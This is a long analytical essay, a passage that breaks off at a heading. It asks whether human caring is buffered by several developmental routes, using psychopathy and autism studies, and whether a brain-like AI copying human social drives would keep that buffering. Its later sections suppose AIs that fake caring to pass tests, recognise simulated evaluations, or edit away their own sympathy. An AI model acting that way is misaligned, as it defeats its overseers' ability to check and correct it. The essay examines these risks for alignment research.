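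The routes that support only behaviour may still lead to concern for others over the years. A boy who shares his sweets to please his father may find that he likes seeing his friend pleased. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, gives the wish for approval a large role in his account of human social drives.

### When one route is weak

If these routes can replace one another, people in whom only one is weak should still care about others. The clearest example, people born unable to feel pain, involves only one part of the distress route. According to Scientific American's *What If We Could Treat Psychopathy in Childhood?*, they respond less than usual to pictures of injured limbs but normally to faces in pain, and their concern for someone who might be hurt varies as much as other people's does. So someone who has never felt pain can still feel for a person who is hurt.

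It's hard to feel for someone whose distress you haven't noticed, so trouble reading minds can get in the way of caring. But autistic people do find other people's distress unpleasant, as *Feeling, caring, knowing* explains, and they score lower than others on perspective-taking but not on emotional empathy. When someone makes another person's point of view clear to them, they seem to show as much concern as anyone. They can still look cold. In Scientific American, Essi Viding gives the example of an autistic child who walks away from someone crying because the crying is too much to bear.

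*The relationship between psychopathy and autism* summarises a small Finnish brain-scan study that compared how 20 autistic men, 19 psychopathic offenders and 19 other men responded to seeing and hearing other people's emotions. In the offenders, brain areas involved in movement and bodily sensation responded weakly to almost every emotion, though not to crying. In the autistic men, the response was weaker only for laughter and disgust.

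Autism also offers a test of the approval route. Keiji Izuma and colleagues reported in 2011 that most people gave more to charity when someone was watching, while autistic adults gave about the same whether or not they were watched.

Weak attachment is harder to study by itself. Children from the Romanian institutions had little chance to form early attachments, and most seem to have kept a good deal of concern for others, but they were also deprived of nearly everything else. Guilt is even harder to isolate, because it usually depends on caring about the person one has harmed. Studying someone who cares about others but never feels guilty would be very informative, though researchers mostly find a lack of guilt together with a lack of empathy.

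Fear of sanction can be weak without much harm to concern, judging from S.M., the woman without an amygdala, who rarely feels fear and is friendly. Fear of sanction can also work well in people who care about nobody. Maung's *Psychopathic personalities and developmental systems* cites research suggesting that people with psychopathic personalities are unusually common in business and politics. In 2001, Sharon Ishikawa, Adrian Raine and colleagues studied psychopathic men recruited through temporary employment agencies. The men without convictions had stronger heart-rate responses to stress than the convicted men and did better on a test of planning, so they may have been better at foreseeing trouble and more bothered by it. They had also committed crimes but had not been caught.

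Norms and reasoning seem to matter even less for concern itself. Toddlers try to comfort a crying person before they know most of the rules. People with Down's syndrome often find abstract argument difficult, but their families usually describe them as affectionate. Conversely, *Rational, emotional, or both?* reviews evidence that people with psychopathy may recognise a moral question perfectly well yet not act on the answer.

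People who are indifferent to an audience, to punishment or to abstract argument can still care about others. That isn't strong evidence for redundancy, because sensitivity to these things may never have supported concern. The serious candidates for supporting concern are attachment and distress at others' distress, with guilt perhaps growing out of them, and two or three routes give much less protection than seven.

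### Offenders told to empathise

If people with psychopathy can empathise but seldom do, their problem is different from an inability to empathise. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes the procedure. Participants first simply watched clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They then watched the clips again and tried to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched or slapped the participants' own hands to find the regions each brain uses for such experiences.

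On the first viewing, those regions responded less in the offenders than in the other group. When both groups tried to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. The team concluded that psychopathy involves a weaker tendency to empathise but a largely intact ability to do so.

That conclusion is based only on brain activity, which is why *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls a similar reading somewhat speculative. With 18 offenders, the study could also have missed a moderate remaining difference. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, add that the offenders may have worked out what the other person felt without feeling much themselves.

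To reduce this problem, Shane and Groat asked 67 offenders on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, to change their own emotions. The participants looked at unpleasant and neutral pictures, with instructions before each one to watch naturally or to try to strengthen or weaken whatever they felt. When they just watched, the high scorers responded less than the others in most brain regions involved in emotion. When they tried to feel more, activity rose in all the groups, and so did their ratings of their own emotions. This makes a purely intellectual response less likely. But people can feel sick at a picture of a wound without caring about the wounded person, so the study is better evidence about emotion in general than about concern.

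Jean Decety's team got a less hopeful result in an experiment with 121 American prisoners, Medical News Today reported. The prisoners looked at pictures of accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined the accident happening to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined someone else in pain, those with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and in the insula, another region involved in emotion. Asking people to think about another person's pain evidently doesn't always produce a normal response. "Imagine that this is happening to someone" may be easier to follow without emotion than "try to feel what he feels".

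Even if Meffert's interpretation is right, it would show an unused ability rather than a spare route to caring. A spare route would have to take over when the main one failed, but in this experiment it took the researcher's instruction to bring the ability into use. The offenders' development seems to have left much of their capacity to share feelings intact but damaged whatever normally activates it, such as attention to other people or an interest in them.

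An ability like this can also serve selfish ends. The team suggested it might explain how the same man can charm people and then hurt them, although nobody knows whether such men switch on their empathy without being told to. A better test for a spare route would follow the instruction with a private chance to help a stranger at some sacrifice to themselves, then repeat the offer a month later without any instruction.

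### Can parents make up for an inherited risk?

Adoption separates the effects of genes from those of upbringing, because adopted children are raised by people who did not provide their genes. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues studied 561 American children, most of whom had joined their adoptive families within days of birth. Children whose biological mothers reported a history of serious antisocial behaviour tended to be slightly more callous at 27 months.

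The team had also filmed many of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute clean-up task when the children were 18 months old, and counted praise such as "good job". Each standard deviation of serious antisocial behaviour in the biological mother went with a rise in the child's callousness of 0.24 standard deviations if the adoptive mother gave little praise, and 0.01 if she gave a lot. The children of mothers who praised more were also less callous overall, even after the team adjusted for the children's callousness at 18 months. That makes it less likely that the link arose only because difficult children discouraged their mothers from praising them.

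Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, call these findings extremely encouraging, but they note that adoptive parents are usually well-off and highly motivated. Few of the children were severely callous, and callousness at 27 months may not last. The adoptive mothers also did the rating, and mothers who praise readily may rate their children more favorably.

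The observers in this study counted praise, although people often describe it as a study of warm parenting. *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience* describes warmth as helping a child to form attachments and to recognise and respond to distress, and praise as rewarding particular good deeds. Praise could therefore have made the children more considerate through their wish for approval, without making them care more. *Dimensions of Parenting and Children's Conduct Problems* (Facci, Baroncelli and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates emotional aspects of parenting from the use of rewards and discipline.

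A companion study of the same families suggests that children can inherit a risk of callousness in two ways. As *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* summarises it, fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless toddlers, who tended to become callous. Biological mothers with little interest in closeness also had more callous children, but the study found no sign that these children had been less affectionate at 18 months. Very positive adoptive parenting protected children from the risk that came through fearlessness.

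*Observed fearlessness and positive parenting interact to predict childhood callous-unemotional behaviors* (Waller, Shaw and Hyde, 2016) found that the same two factors interact in boys from low-income families. These boys weren't adopted, so genes that parents and sons share could explain part of the result.

A 1997 study by Grazyna Kochanska indicates how a fearless child might learn to care by another route. She compared toddlers of different temperaments and later measured their consciences, partly by whether they kept to rules when nobody was watching. Fearful children developed a stronger conscience if their mothers used gentle discipline, presumably because a mild reproach was enough to bother them. In fearless children, discipline made little difference, but a secure and responsive relationship with the mother predicted a stronger conscience. This is the closest thing in the literature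 to evidence of independent routes to caring, although a child who keeps rules when alone may have absorbed them without absorbing the reasons for them.

Treatment for callous children uses the same idea. Scientific American describes a therapy from Eva Kimonis's group for children aged three to seven with conduct disorder and serious CU traits, given in 21 weekly sessions. A therapist behind a one-way mirror watches parent and child play and coaches the parent through a headset. The sessions first rebuild warmth, then add consistent limits, relying on rewards as far as possible because punishment seldom changes how these children behave. Parents also teach the child to recognise distress in faces and voices.

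Forty-five families took part in Kimonis's study of a therapy that works on warmth, rewards and the recognition of distress. Kimonis distinguished primary callous-unemotional (CU) traits, which seem mostly genetic, from secondary traits, which follow maltreatment or trauma. Among children with primary traits who finished the therapy, 58% no longer met the clinical criteria three months later. Children with secondary traits also improved, but then slipped back. We would need to compare the treated children with similar untreated children to know how much the therapy achieved, since about half of children with CU traits never develop psychopathy anyway. The therapy also combines three components, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered.

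Some of these children may simply have learned to behave. Kimonis reports that they went from obeying a parent perhaps 20% of the time to 80%, but obedience is not concern. Viding and McCrory write that researchers don't know whether children who improve come to respond to distress more normally or compensate through other processes. Those other processes would be a spare route to caring only if they supported concern.

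One case in the Scientific American article suggests that winning someone's approval can lead a person to care about others. A young man it calls Alex hurt other children at preschool and went on to commit armed robberies. Neither his parents' discipline nor repeated arrests changed him much. Then an employer he admired began to praise his work. Alex says he owned up to mistakes because he had come to care about the people at work, and that silly films now make him cry. He was also growing up, and had begun to apologise to his mother before he met the employer, so the praise may have had less effect than he thinks.

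### The test of a spare

If two routes to caring can replace each other, damage to only one should do little harm, but damage to both should do a lot. The table uses invented scores to show what we would expect under three arrangements, on a hypothetical scale of concern where the average person scores 100.

| | First route lost | Second route lost | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each can replace the other | 95 | 95 | 30 |
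| Each adds its own share | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Only the first matters | 30 | 100 | 30 |

Counting diagnoses would make the first two arrangements hard to tell apart. If psychologists call anyone who scores below 70 callous, then in the second row nobody who has lost one route counts as callous, and everyone who has lost both does. That looks like redundancy, although neither route has compensated for the other. The test needs scores with fixed units, for the same reason that the test for buffered genes does.

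Nobody appears to have run this test on people's routes to caring. Hyde's adoption study comes closest, because inherited risk mattered when toddlers received little praise and hardly mattered when they received a lot. But the risk was inferred from the birth mother's antisocial behaviour, so we can't tell which of the child's routes it had weakened, if any. The result may also come from the scale. If toddlers who receive a lot of praise mostly get the lowest possible callousness score, the scale would show little effect of inherited risk among them.

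A proper test would start with a large sample of ordinary people. Researchers would measure each route separately and find the people who are weak in only one. They would then measure how much these people give up in private for someone they will never meet, and compare them with the much smaller number who are weak in two. As with the gene test, prisons and clinics would be poor places to recruit.

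### One fault, several routes

As in the bow tie, spare routes help little if they all depend on one shared part. Suppose that each of $n$ routes fails in a fraction $p$ of people, independently, and that some shared part fails in a fraction $q$ and takes every route with it. The share of people left with no route at all is

$$q+(1-q)\,p^n.$$

If each route to caring fails independently in one person in ten, seven routes leave only one person in 10 million without a working route. If all the routes also depend on a shared part that fails in one person in 200, two routes leave 1.5% of people without a working route, three leave 0.6%, and seven leave 0.5%. Routes beyond the third therefore make little difference, and the number of uncaring people depends mainly on how often the shared part fails.

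There is some evidence that five of the seven routes to caring can be weak in the same children. Viding and McCrory describe children with both disruptive behaviour and callous-unemotional (CU) traits as lacking empathy and guilt, unmoved by punishment, little interested in adults' approval, and without the usual need for closeness.

However, children enter these studies because they behave badly. A girl with little empathy who badly wants her teacher's approval may cause no trouble, so nobody refers her to a clinic. Clinics would therefore tend to see children in whom several supports had failed, even if the supports failed independently. Some of the Romanian adoptees were callous but had no conduct disorder, which shows that quieter cases exist. Only a study of children in the general population could show how strongly the weaknesses are correlated.

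*The emergence of psychopathy* (2006) proposes that genetic differences make punishment less noticeable to the child, perhaps by disturbing noradrenaline, one of the brain's chemical signals. In this theory, the amygdala then fails to connect harmful acts with their unpleasant results, and the child never learns to avoid hurting people. If another person's distress also works as a punishment, this single fault would weaken the distress route, guilt and the fear of sanction together.

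S.M. is a difficult case for this theory because she lost her amygdala but didn't become callous. A faulty amygdala might do more harm than a missing one, as is true of tubulin proteins, but nobody has shown this for the amygdala. Her disease may also have spared her amygdala during the years when she learned most about other people.

Two routes to caring can also depend on the same parent. In *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, parents with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy were harsher and less warm, and their adolescent children were more callous. Such a parent may pass on a genetic risk and also fail to provide the warmth that might offset it, so the main route and its backup can fail together. Adoption breaks this link, so among children raised by their biological parents, the protection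 found in Hyde's study may be least available to those who most need it.

Maung responds to single-fault theories by arguing that no single factor is enough to produce psychopathy. He draws on developmental systems theory, a school in the philosophy of biology that treats a trait as the product of many interacting influences, including genes, parents and culture, none of which directs development alone. On this view, a fault's effect depends on when it occurs and on everything else in the child's life. Maung cites a study in which harsh parenting predicted callousness when it occurred in early infancy, but defiance when it occurred in later toddlerhood.

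If that is literally true, it implies some redundancy, although Maung doesn't draw this conclusion. If psychopathy required both an inherited risk and a cold upbringing, a child with only one of them would still care about others, which is what a spare route would achieve. But Maung's evidence is mostly about factors that raise or lower the risk, and a factor can do that without being required.

One of his examples even points away from buffering. In a study of a dopamine-receptor gene, people with a certain variant had more psychopathic traits after poor care in infancy and the fewest after good care. A variant like that makes a child more sensitive to care of both kinds, which is the opposite of canalization. (Viding and McCrory doubt that such single-gene findings are reliable.)

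Interaction can also spread damage as easily as contain it. A parent has few reasons to praise a callous child and many to get angry, and the parent's coldness may then make the child more callous. *The emergence of psychopathy* adds that, in animal studies, experience changes how strongly the brain's emotional systems respond but doesn't build them. If human brains are similar, good care could strengthen a weak response to distress but couldn't create a missing one.

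Early learning may be the most important part that the routes share, because it could link routes that are separate in adults. A baby's distress at another's cries may help her form attachments, and both may later help her learn guilt. Once she has formed attachments and learned guilt, losing the original distress response might have little effect. If so, the routes become more independent with age, and the same fault should disable several of them in an infant but only one in an adult. Anderson's two patients fit this pattern, since prefrontal damage in infancy weakened several routes at once, while adults with similar injuries usually keep at least their moral reasoning.

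## Would an AI copy of human social drives inherit the buffering?

Human caring may get its protection from the way a brain grows, from what a child experiences later, or from both. An AI doesn't grow in a womb and needn't have a childhood, so whether it would share any of that protection depends on whether its makers copy a finished brain, the drives that shape one, or the behaviour that results.

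### A brain, its drives or its behaviour

A whole-brain emulation would be a computer simulation of one adult's brain, built from a scan that captures its connections. It would start with whatever concern for others that adult had, including the results of every repair the brain made while growing. It wouldn't develop again, so it would need no protection against faulty genes or an infection before birth. Errors in the scan would be more like an injury in adulthood, and the evidence about adult injuries is mixed. Adults with prefrontal damage usually keep their moral reasoning, but voles bond less well if a drug blocks the oxytocin receptor in adulthood than if they are born without the receptor.

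Brains also need constant upkeep, such as replacing the proteins in their synapses. If engineers left this out, an emulation might start out kind but not stay that way. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, expects that even with good scans, getting an emulation running without dangerous changes to its personality would be slow and difficult.

A brain-like AI with social drives written into its code would have the drives without the buffering. The strength of a drive in a person is probably set by many genes and by feedback during growth, whereas in software an engineer would set it by typing a number. Mutations and infections don't affect that number, which removes most of the disturbances that human development has to cope with. But if the engineer types the wrong number, the code contains no record of the right one.

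Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that models trained on human text aren't ruthless by default, because they imitate people and most people aren't ruthless. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) But he thinks they copy what a person is like at one time better than how a person changes. In his example, a model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. If this is true of morals too, the model would behave like a kind person but lack whatever brings that person back to kindness after a lapse.

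One reader replied that an AI with this limitation is a poor imitation of a human, and that a better one might pick up the human way of learning along with human decency. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks an AI that keeps making discoveries without new human data would need some way to choose which ideas to keep, and would have to judge them by whether they achieve its goals. He expects this selection to dilute, over time, what the AI had learned from people.

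### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, bases his proposal for brain-like AI on a theory of the brain. According to Asterisk, he divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system includes the cortex and can do little useful at birth. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and sends the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning system learns.

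The genome can build a circuit that rewards sweet tastes because the tongue detects sugar. It is less clear how it could build one that rewards a friend's happiness, because a child has to learn what a friend is. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the brain relies on overlap between thoughts. "His stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons as "my stomach is getting punched", so watching someone else get hit sends the steering system a weak signal to cringe, which an innate circuit can then respond to. The response could be pity or pleasure, depending on the circuit and on who got hit.

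Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details but mentions some evidence that fits it. For instance, the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in a mouse's brain, as one would expect if evolution had put many specific instructions there. This is discouraging for engineers because it suggests there may be a lot to copy.

Byrnes proposes to work out which innate circuits produce compassion and respect for norms, and use them as a starting point for an AI's reward function. He concentrates on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. "Approval Reward" makes it feel good when a friend thinks well of you, and over time grows into pride and a wish to live up to a self-image.

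He thinks an AI needs both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin to maximise pleasure. Approval Reward should restrain it, because people object to such treatment and an AI that took pride in respecting them wouldn't want to do it.

Byrnes would probably leave out the versions of these drives that people direct at enemies, which make others' suffering enjoyable and fights attractive. He also doesn't think love, play or loneliness would help make an AI safe. But if some of these are backup ways for caring to develop, an AI without them would be less well protected than a person against a severe deficit of caring. Byrnes worries that leaving out a major emotion might also interfere with the AI's ability to simulate what people feel.

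He currently prefers a plan to build an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and sharing it, even when people don't want to hear it. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others he can think of seem worse.

### What sociopaths show

Byrnes also cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that a brain-like AI could lack compassion. Such people can make plans and live independently, so a brain's learning methods can evidently work well without much concern for others. He adds that such an AI would be easier to build than a caring one, because someone would have to add compassion to the code and nobody yet knows how.

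The rarity of psychopathy is not evidence against the claim that such an AI is possible, since one example is enough to show that. It also gives little reason to expect a brain-like AI to turn out kind. Nearly everyone in the surveys was born with human social drives, so the surveys measure how often caring fails in people who have those drives, not how often it would appear without them.

A better objection is that sociopaths may not lack social drives. Byrnes thinks they have some, though very different from other people's. He has guessed, with low confidence, that the typical case involves general under-arousal, in which the body and brain respond weakly to most things. In his theory, how much you want someone's approval depends on how much arousal you feel when you think about that person. An engineer could then copy both social drives exactly and still produce a sociopath by setting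 the general level of arousal too low. If he is right, sociopaths are weaker evidence about an AI with no social drives, but they suggest another way a copy could fail.

The claim that an uncaring AI is easier to build doesn't depend on sociopaths. Econlib (2016), replying to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry about AI, because humans aren't automatically nice either. The worry would be justified only if AIs had a real chance of being dangerously un-nice, which Econlib considered plausible.

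Byrnes argues that some AIs do impressive things by searching for whatever actions best achieve a goal, and that such a search considers every method that works unless someone has ruled it out. An AI with the goal "make the human happy" may give the human drugs, and "don't lie" may become "don't get caught lying". In Byrnes's view, human social drives evolved to prevent this. This seems right about what happens when engineers leave such drives out, but it doesn't show how accurately they would have to copy them.

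### Are crude drives enough?

Shard theory offers some hope that a rough copy of human social drives could be enough. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises this work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who was then at CHAI. They argue that human values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that form when something rewarding happens. Suppose you tell a joke and your friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit your friend. After many such occasions, you value the friendship, and that value influences your decisions in situations like the ones that formed it.

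To make people value friendship, the genome only has to make smiles rewarding, and needn't contain a description of friendship. Nearly everyone ends up valuing friends, although people's brains and childhoods differ in many ways. If crude drives and ordinary learning produce this result so reliably in humans, perhaps they would in a machine too.

However, some of that reliability comes from the child's surroundings. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of goslings, which learn what to follow between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Their detector is so crude that they will follow a boot or a box. It works in nature because the object in front of a gosling is almost always its mother. Similarly, a baby that finds smiling faces rewarding usually sees the faces of people who love it. An AI with the same crude drive might spend its early training seeing smiles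 from actors in videos or from customers it flatters.

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection, arguing that shard theory relies too much on learning to explain the results of twin studies. These studies find that many human values and attitudes are substantially heritable, often more so in adults than in children. Estimates for callous-unemotional traits partly support him, since most put heritability near 0.6 and several find almost no effect of the shared home.

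I don't think heritability refutes shard theory, because genes could affect values by making some drives stronger than others. Byrnes holds roughly this view of personality. Heritability also can't explain where the values that everyone shares come from, since it only concerns differences between people. But it does show that learning doesn't bring every starting point to the same result. Two children can grow up in the same house and become unequally kind partly because their genes differ.

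We can use heritability to estimate very roughly how far a copy could stray. If heritability is 0.6, a genetic difference of one standard deviation goes with an average difference in callousness of about 0.77 standard deviations (the square root of 0.6). If larger differences had proportional effects, a copy that was off by the equivalent of three genetic standard deviations in the callous direction would average 2.3 standard deviations more callous than people do. That is slightly beyond the cut-off that 1.2% of people would exceed if callousness were normally distributed. So even if human caring is very reliable, its reliability shows only that it tolerates errors about as large as the differences between people.

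Nobody knows how widely the strength of a human social drive varies. If its standard deviation were 20% of the average, an engineer who got the strength wrong by 20% would still produce a drive within the ordinary human range. If it were 5%, the same error would produce a drive weaker or stronger than almost anyone has ever had.

### Is human value fragile?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has argued that an AI whose values differ slightly from ours may not be a catastrophe. People's values also differ, and most of us don't think a future shaped by someone with somewhat different values would be worthless. She also points out that AI can draw convincing human faces, although nobody could write down everything that makes a face look right. Perhaps AI could learn human values from examples just as well.

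In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future designed by an AI with nearly all our values could still be worthless if one of them was missing. His best-known example is boredom. An AI that valued pleasure but not novelty might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. He later compared leaving out one value to getting one digit of a ten-digit phone number wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like the person you wanted.

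Grace's argument from human differences is about values with slightly different strengths, while Yudkowsky's is about a missing value, so the two claims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a good future needs ten ingredients. If its worth is their sum, losing one lowers it by 10%. If its worth is their product, losing one leaves nothing, and having 10% too little of each leaves about 35%. The truth is probably in between, with a few irreplaceable ingredients and others that matter much less.

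Byrnes's heroin example fits Yudkowsky's claim, since the AI has a real human drive but lacks the drive that would restrain it. Grace's comparison with other people is also weaker than it looks, because neighbours and courts limit how far most people can act on values that differ from ours. A fairer comparison would be a person with slightly odd values and complete control over the future, and I doubt many people would find that as reassuring.

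Byrnes is hopeful that Sympathy Reward can be set to a useful strength. If it is far too strong, the AI cares only about pleasure, and if it is almost zero, it has no effect. Between these extremes there should be a range of strengths that do some good without overwhelming everything else. He admits that this argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting. The argument also leaves open how wide the range is, which an engineer would most need to know.

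### A 20% error, worked through

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Imagine an AI with a drive to help people in distress, and suppose the engineers have to choose three settings for it:

- The **gain** is the reward for helping someone. Its intended value is 1.0. Ignoring the person and getting on with other work earns 0.9, while accepting that someone doesn't want help earns 1.1.
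- The **trigger** is the score above which the AI treats something as a person. People score 100 on average and dolls 50, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the intended threshold is 75.
- The **learning window** is the time in which the AI learns whose distress matters. It should close on day 100, when the engineers release the AI. The AI first meets people on day 85.

In the last column, some extra mechanism detects each error and removes three quarters of it.

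| Setting | Error | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.8 | The AI learns to ignore people | At 0.95, it still learns to help |
| Gain | 1.2 | The AI forces help on people who refuse it | At 1.05, it still accepts a refusal |
| Trigger | 90 | It overlooks 16% of people | It overlooks 1.7% |
| Trigger | 60 | It treats 16% of dolls as people | It treats 1.7% of dolls as people |
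| Window | Closes on day 80 | It meets nobody in time | It has 10 of the planned 15 days |
| Window | Closes on day 120 | Strangers can reshape it for 20 days | Strangers can reshape it for 5 days |

The same percentage error does different damage depending on whether it affects the gain or the trigger. If the gain is too low, learning makes the error worse, because the AI keeps choosing whichever action yields slightly more reward. If the trigger threshold is too high, the AI treats most people well and is indifferent to the rest, so testing it on the wrong sample of people would not reveal the problem. Byrnes worries both about an AI that is as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria and about one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

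A second drive can sometimes substitute for a correction to the first. If the AI also receives 0.15 in approval whenever someone sees it help, the gain from helping rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and the AI helps. When nobody is watching, helping earns only 0.8 and the AI goes back to its other work. An engineer who watched every test would therefore think the first drive was correct.

The correcting mechanism needs a target, and that target can be wrong too. If an engineer mistakenly sets the target gain to 0.8, the mechanism will hold the gain there and undo later attempts to raise it. Natural selection can adjust such targets in animals over many generations, but engineers would have to set an AI's targets correctly themselves. Still, one target may be easier to check than everything that depends on it.

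There may be no safe length for the learning window. Byrnes describes a "visceral reaction updating dilemma": an AI that keeps learning from new judgments of good and bad will eventually meet situations in which those judgments no longer match what people intended. But if it stops learning, its old reactions will lose their original meaning as its understanding of the world changes. He leans towards letting the AI keep learning, partly because people never entirely stop either.

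### Conditions no ancestor met

The main objection to relying on human buffering is that it evolved for our ancestors' conditions. A brain-like AI would have a different kind of body or none, might become far more powerful than anyone around it, and might be able to rewrite itself. Byrnes's preferred plan relies on an odd interaction between a dislike of confusion and a wish for approval, which he thinks makes people like him honest. He argues both sides of whether something so convoluted could survive these changes, and doesn't settle the question.

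The yeast results and the comparison of famine with tobacco smoke give some reason to think that buffering can protect against disturbances that played no part in its evolution. But both concern living things that already have buffering, and an AI with written drives may have none.

A change of architecture could break a drive even if its code is correct. Byrnes's proposed circuit needs concepts of human feelings that the reward function can recognise. People may form these concepts by having the feelings themselves. For an AI, he leans towards letting it watch many videos of people and then having engineers search its network for the right concepts. If the engineers label embarrassment as fear, Sympathy Reward will run as written but respond to the wrong feeling.

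Power might matter even more. Byrnes says that when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever catch, so a motive for honesty that depended on fear of being caught would disappear. But Byrnes also hates being dishonest when the other person wouldn't mind, and he readily annoys people when he is confident he is right, so pride in being honest seems to move him more than fear does. He concludes that motives like this pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of mind.

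Human history doesn't settle the question, because no one has ever had that much power. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through three decades of great power in Singapore. But Lee is only one example, and he still had colleagues and voters.

A person can resolve to be less greedy but can't delete greed, whereas an AI that could edit its own drives might remove any that obstructed the others, possibly including sympathy. Some supporters of shard theory reply that an AI which cares about people would protect that concern, much as a devoted father would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to his children. This works if the concern is already strong enough to influence the decision, which a weak or distorted concern might not be. Byrnes thinks his plans would remain stable if they worked at all, though he says he hasn't thought about it very carefully.

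An AI might also not grow up among equals. Small children hit and bite more than people of any other age, but they are too weak to do much harm. They learn to stop while other children can hit back and adults can pick them up. The psychologist Paul Bloom has said that a two-year-old with an adult's strength would be terrifying. An AI could become powerful before it had learned restraint, and it might never depend on anyone who was free to leave.

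Engineers could try to provide such a childhood by training young AIs together in a simulated world. But the AIs might learn to care about one another and not about humans, who would be neither their equals nor their playmates.

### Test, retrain, discard

Unlike parents, engineers can train a thousand versions of an AI with slightly different drives, see which turn out kind, and delete the rest. They can also put the same version through a hundred different upbringings. Byrnes's scenario assumes that training a brain-like AI is cheap, so engineers could repeat such experiments quickly.

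This would let them build some buffering of their own. They could measure how the strength of each drive affects behaviour, as researchers did for Fgf8 and mouse skulls, and set each drive in the middle of a flat stretch of its curve, where moderate errors in either direction would do little harm. If every curve turned out to be steep, they would at least learn that the design was dangerous.

But a test may select AIs that only seem to care. Suppose half of the thousand versions care about people, and all of these pass the test. If 10% of the others also pass, 91% of the versions the engineers keep will care. If the uncaring versions are clever enough to see what the engineers want, and 90% of them pass as a result, that share falls to 53%, hardly better than the 50% expected from picking at random.

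Byrnes thinks this kind of deception is likely if the AI learns from approval. Seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because seeming honest has an immediate effect on the listener. Engineers also have to test the AI while they are still in charge. They can simulate a world in which nobody could stop it, but a capable AI might recognise the simulation. How the AI behaves when it really has that power matters most, but if it behaved badly then, it would be too late for anyone to retrain it.

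There may also be little time to test. In Byrnes's scenario, other groups are between a few months and two years behind the first, and a group that stops to test thoroughly may lose its lead to one that doesn't. So testing is a real advantage over evolution for faults that show early and in weak systems, but it offers much less for faults that appear only when a system is very powerful.

### The same fault in every copy

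Human failures of caring are scattered across the population. If one adult in 300 has a severe deficit, a city of a million adults has about 3,300 such people and 996,700 others who can refuse to cooperate with them, warn their neighbours or lock them up. Suppose an AI design has the same one-in-300 chance of lacking concern, and a company runs a million copies of it. The expected number of uncaring individuals is still about 3,300. But because the copies share a design, probably either none of them has the fault or all of them do. If all of them do, there is no caring majority to keep them in check.

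Copies are also bad at checking one another's work. If three people each have an independent 1% chance of missing a fraud, all three will miss it one time in a million. Three copies with a shared blind spot may all miss it one time in a hundred.

A badly set trigger shared by every copy of an AI might cause no harm until the copies met an unfamiliar group of people, and then every copy that met them would fail in the same way. If the copies kept learning, they would gradually diverge, which might limit a shared fault but could also create new ones.

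Buying AIs from several companies would help only if the companies designed them differently. Byrnes notes that most groups now working towards something like brain-like AI are strongly committed to publishing their ideas and code. If one group published a reward function that seemed to work, others might well adopt it, along with its mistakes.

One clear benefit of identical copies is that a company can correct a fault in all of them, which nobody can do for people. The company could also give several AIs different social drives and have them check each other's work. But its engineers would have to design and test each set of drives separately, and the AIs might still share faults if the same people chose the tests.

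## Do trained AI systems show buffering of their own?

Nobody has built a brain-like AI with copies of human social drives, so nobody can test whether one would be buffered. The closest experiments use large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Engineers first train such a model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it into a useful and well-behaved assistant by training it further on much smaller sets of examples. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections.

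These systems don't copy human drives. Experiments on them tell us something about trained networks in general, but only a little about a brain-like AI. The disturbances also match the biological ones only roughly:

| Disturbance in people | Nearest counterpart in a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental noise | A different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of examples | Many experiments change the seed only for the short final stage of training |
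| Mutation | Damaged weights | A mutation is present throughout development, but researchers usually damage a finished network |
| Harm before birth | Contaminated training data | A fetus doesn't learn from alcohol, but a model does learn from bad examples |

Damaged weights are the poorest match, because removing part of a finished network is more like blocking the oxytocin receptor in an adult vole than like breeding a vole without the gene for it. A mistake in a reward function would be closer to a mutation, because it would be present throughout training.

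A model trained on contaminated data may behave badly only because it learned the behaviour in the examples. Damage that spreads to behaviour the examples didn't cover is a better sign of weak buffering.

### Changing the seed

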